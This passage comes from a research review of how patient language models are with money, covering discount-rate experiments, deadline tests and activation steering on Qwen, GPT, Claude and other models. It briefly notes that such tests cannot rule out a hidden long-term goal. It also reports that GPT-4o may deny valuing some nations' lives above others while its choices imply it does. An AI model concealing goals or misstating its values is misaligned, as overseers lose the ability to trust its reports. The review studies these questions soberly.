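| Qwen3-4B | questionnaire | 0.0025 | $69 |
| Qwen3-4B | switching points (median of 26) | 0.018 | $24 |
| Qwen3-8B | switching points (median of 8) | 0.057 | $9 |

Qwen3-4B is about five times as patient as people when measured by the questionnaire, but less patient than people when measured by its switching points. The search found no switching point for Qwen3-8B on 19 of the 27 questions, so its median describes only a minority of its choices.

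The models still gave erratic answers when asked to write out their reasoning first. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and on a similar offer it had mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. Playing a heroin user, it argued for taking $47 today over either $924 or $925 in 160 days, but its final answer was "now" for $924 and "later" for $925. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had immediately, and described this as practice in impulse control.

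According to the appendix that reports these results, the models lack stable preferences about time and show extreme present bias when researchers look beyond the questionnaire. This is hard to reconcile with the headline claim that language models are more patient than people. The claim may still be true of Gemini and Claude, but the only evidence for that is their answers to the 27 questions.

Even the lowest k in the table, 0.0016, implies little patience by the standards of the earlier sections. If the curve held for a full year, an agent with that k would value $100 received a year from now at $63, while an agent that discounts at 3% a year would value it at $97.

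### Choices that ignore the delay

A discounting agent should require more compensation for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this with several open models in *Sparks of Rationality*, using sums of $6 to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They varied the delay and the extra payment separately and estimated how each affected the chance that a model would wait.

Any normal discount function requires more compensation for a longer delay, but most models did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, even when it reasoned before answering. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more. Sadness makes people less willing to wait for money. Tak and colleagues tried to induce it in the models, but this did not reliably produce sensible trade-offs.

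The test could not have identified a very patient agent. The least generous offer it could include is $55 in 180 days instead of $54 today. An agent that discounts at 3% a year and one that discounts at 0.1% would both accept this and every other offer to wait. If the choice were between $1,000 now and a larger sum in five years, only sums between about $1,005 and $1,159 would distinguish the two agents.

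In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can adjust their patience on request, as an assistant might have to do for different users. They gave 12 models a numbered list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum available sooner, such as 19 cents now. Each model had to give the number of the first choice in which it would wait.

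The researchers converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so a model's discount factor could shift by at most 0.33 between instructions to be present-oriented and future-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both designed to reason before they answer, shifted by nearly that much. Some others, including GPT-4o, tended to discount more steeply when told to think of the future. A few models gave the same answer every time.

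DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also favoured later money when told to act as a finance minister and earlier money when told to imagine a national disaster. They leaned towards later money when told to act as an AI. But none of the 12 models changed its answers based on whether it was playing someone in Iran, Europe or the United States. For the two models that responded well, the test seems to have measured the patience of whatever character the prompt described, so it is unclear how patient they are themselves.

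### Money that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts stated a date by which the result would be judged. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so it is the only sensible choice.

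Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B and the model the researchers studied most closely, chose the sum that could not arrive in time in 47 to 53% of these cases. The rate was close to half because the model nearly always took whichever option came first in the prompt, and the researchers listed each option first half the time. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing sensibly only 24% of the time, because it leaned towards the larger sum. With a five-year deadline, it chose the ten-year payment 92% of the time.

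Leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, made the sensible choice in 95 to 100% of cases. The larger payment arrives at ten years, so the earlier payment is the correct choice for any shorter deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models only follow a simple rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline is less than ten years away, but this rule gives the correct answer, so using it is no sign of poor reasoning. Deadlines of 20 and 50 years provide better evidence because both payments can meet them. At those deadlines, the choices of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to depend on the order of the options, while those of Claude Opus 4.7 stayed almost the same.

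The prompts without a deadline are a better test of patience, because meeting a deadline requires understanding rather than patience. On those prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it every time when it was listed second but only 23% of the time when it was listed first, so its 62% average is weak evidence of any preference.

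An agent with a discount rate below about 18% a year would wait for $100,000 rather than take $20,000, and one with a rate below about 40% would wait for $500,000. GPT-5.4 chose to wait for the $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for the larger sums every time. This could mean that its discount rate for money is near 18%, although its choices also varied a little with the order of the options.

The original Qwen3-4B chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months in 97% of cases, which doesn't fit either of its earlier results. At the discount rate from the questionnaire (k = 0.0025), the $100,000 is worth about $9,900 now and the $20,000 about $13,700. At the rate from its switching points (k = 0.018), the values are about $1,500 and $4,700. The model should have taken the smaller sum at either rate, so no single hyperbolic discount rate describes it.

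### Turning patience up and down

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that handle choices about time. They copied a component's activity from a run with one prompt into a run with another and checked whether the model's choice changed. Several methods pointed to the later layers, particularly one about two thirds of the way through the network.

They then used *activation steering*, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. The pattern they added distinguishes long-term from short-term answers. At the best setting, it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. Steering toward the long term also shifted the model's free text from dealing with emergencies to discussing strategy, while steering the opposite way made short-term answers more likely.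 Stronger steering made the writing worse.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model. It hints that developers may one day be able to adjust a system's patience directly, in addition to using the training methods in the previous section. But a stronger leaning towards long-term answers does not always improve planning. The original Qwen3-4B missed its deadlines because it leaned that way too much.

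### Which results to believe

Results for GPT-4o vary greatly with the method. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, it had a smooth discount curve, while Mazyaki and colleagues found its answers so scattered that they compared models like it to random number generators. The first experiment used $1,000 and separate choices, and combined many answers with the options in both orders. The second used 20 cents and asked for a single number that summed up eight choices. Both findings may be accurate, because averaging can turn noisy answers into a smooth curve, and misunderstanding a question can hide a real preference.

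The best evidence of stable answers comes from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), which tested leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025. It estimated the yearly interest rate implied by each model's choices between earlier and later payments, and scored how consistent those choices were. It also scored each model on a similar task with one clear objective, which helps to detect models that look impatient only because they miscalculate which option pays more.

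Most of the recent models scored well on both checks, and rewording the questions in 36 ways barely changed the implied rates. The instability in the other studies therefore seems to occur mainly in small or older models. *Sparks of Rationality* tested only open models, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for switching points only in two small Qwen models.

But Fish and colleagues varied the wording of only one kind of question. Although Qwen3-4B's answers to the questionnaire were 89% consistent, a different method gave a discount rate seven times as high. To establish that a leading model has a discount rate, researchers would have to find roughly the same rate using several methods, different sums, and delays of both weeks and years. They would also need to test the newest systems separately, since models have changed a great deal since GPT-4o.

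### Money is not welfare

Even if a leading model had a stable discount rate for money, that rate would not be its pure time preference, because money can earn a return. A model that knows this might advise taking $1,000 now over $1,040 in a year and still care as much about future people as about present ones.

The choices are also hypothetical. The model doesn't receive the money or live through the wait, so its answer may describe what a sensible person would do. Neither these answers nor training scores can rule out a hidden long-term goal.

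None of these experiments requires a model to trade human welfare now against human welfare later. Mazeika and colleagues came closest, but they compared numbers of lives in different countries, not at different times. They inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Adding dates to the choices would let researchers measure a model's pure time preference. They could ask it to choose between saving one life this year and saving N lives in 100 years, and find the N at which its answer changes. A switch at about 1.1 lives would imply a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, a switch at 2.7 would imply 1%, and a switch at 19 would imply 3%. The question would have to say that both rescues were certain to succeed and that the people saved would have equally long and good lives. Otherwise the answer might reflect doubts about the distant rescue.

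Asking a model directly for its view would be less informative than examining its choices. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked, even though its choices imply that it does. A model that has read the philosophical debate about discounting could likewise argue for a discount rate of zero but make choices that imply a different rate when it compares particular cases.

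Patience might also show in what an agent does over a long task. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Deng and colleagues had language models bargain with each other under Rubinstein's rules and concluded that the models have "some kind of internal discount factors". In one of Fish and colleagues' own tests, an agent sets prices for 100 periods without knowing what customers will pay. It has to try different prices to learn how to earn more later, and may lose profit early on by doing so.

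In tests of this kind, early models explored too little, which can look like impatience. But a model may also stop exploring because it underestimates how much it still has to learn. Newer models generally score higher on these tasks. To separate patience from skill, researchers could tell an agent exactly how customers will respond and let it choose between a profit in period 10 and a larger one in period 90. A test involving human welfare would need to have the agent allocate something like medicine instead, with some patients arriving early in the task and others near the end.
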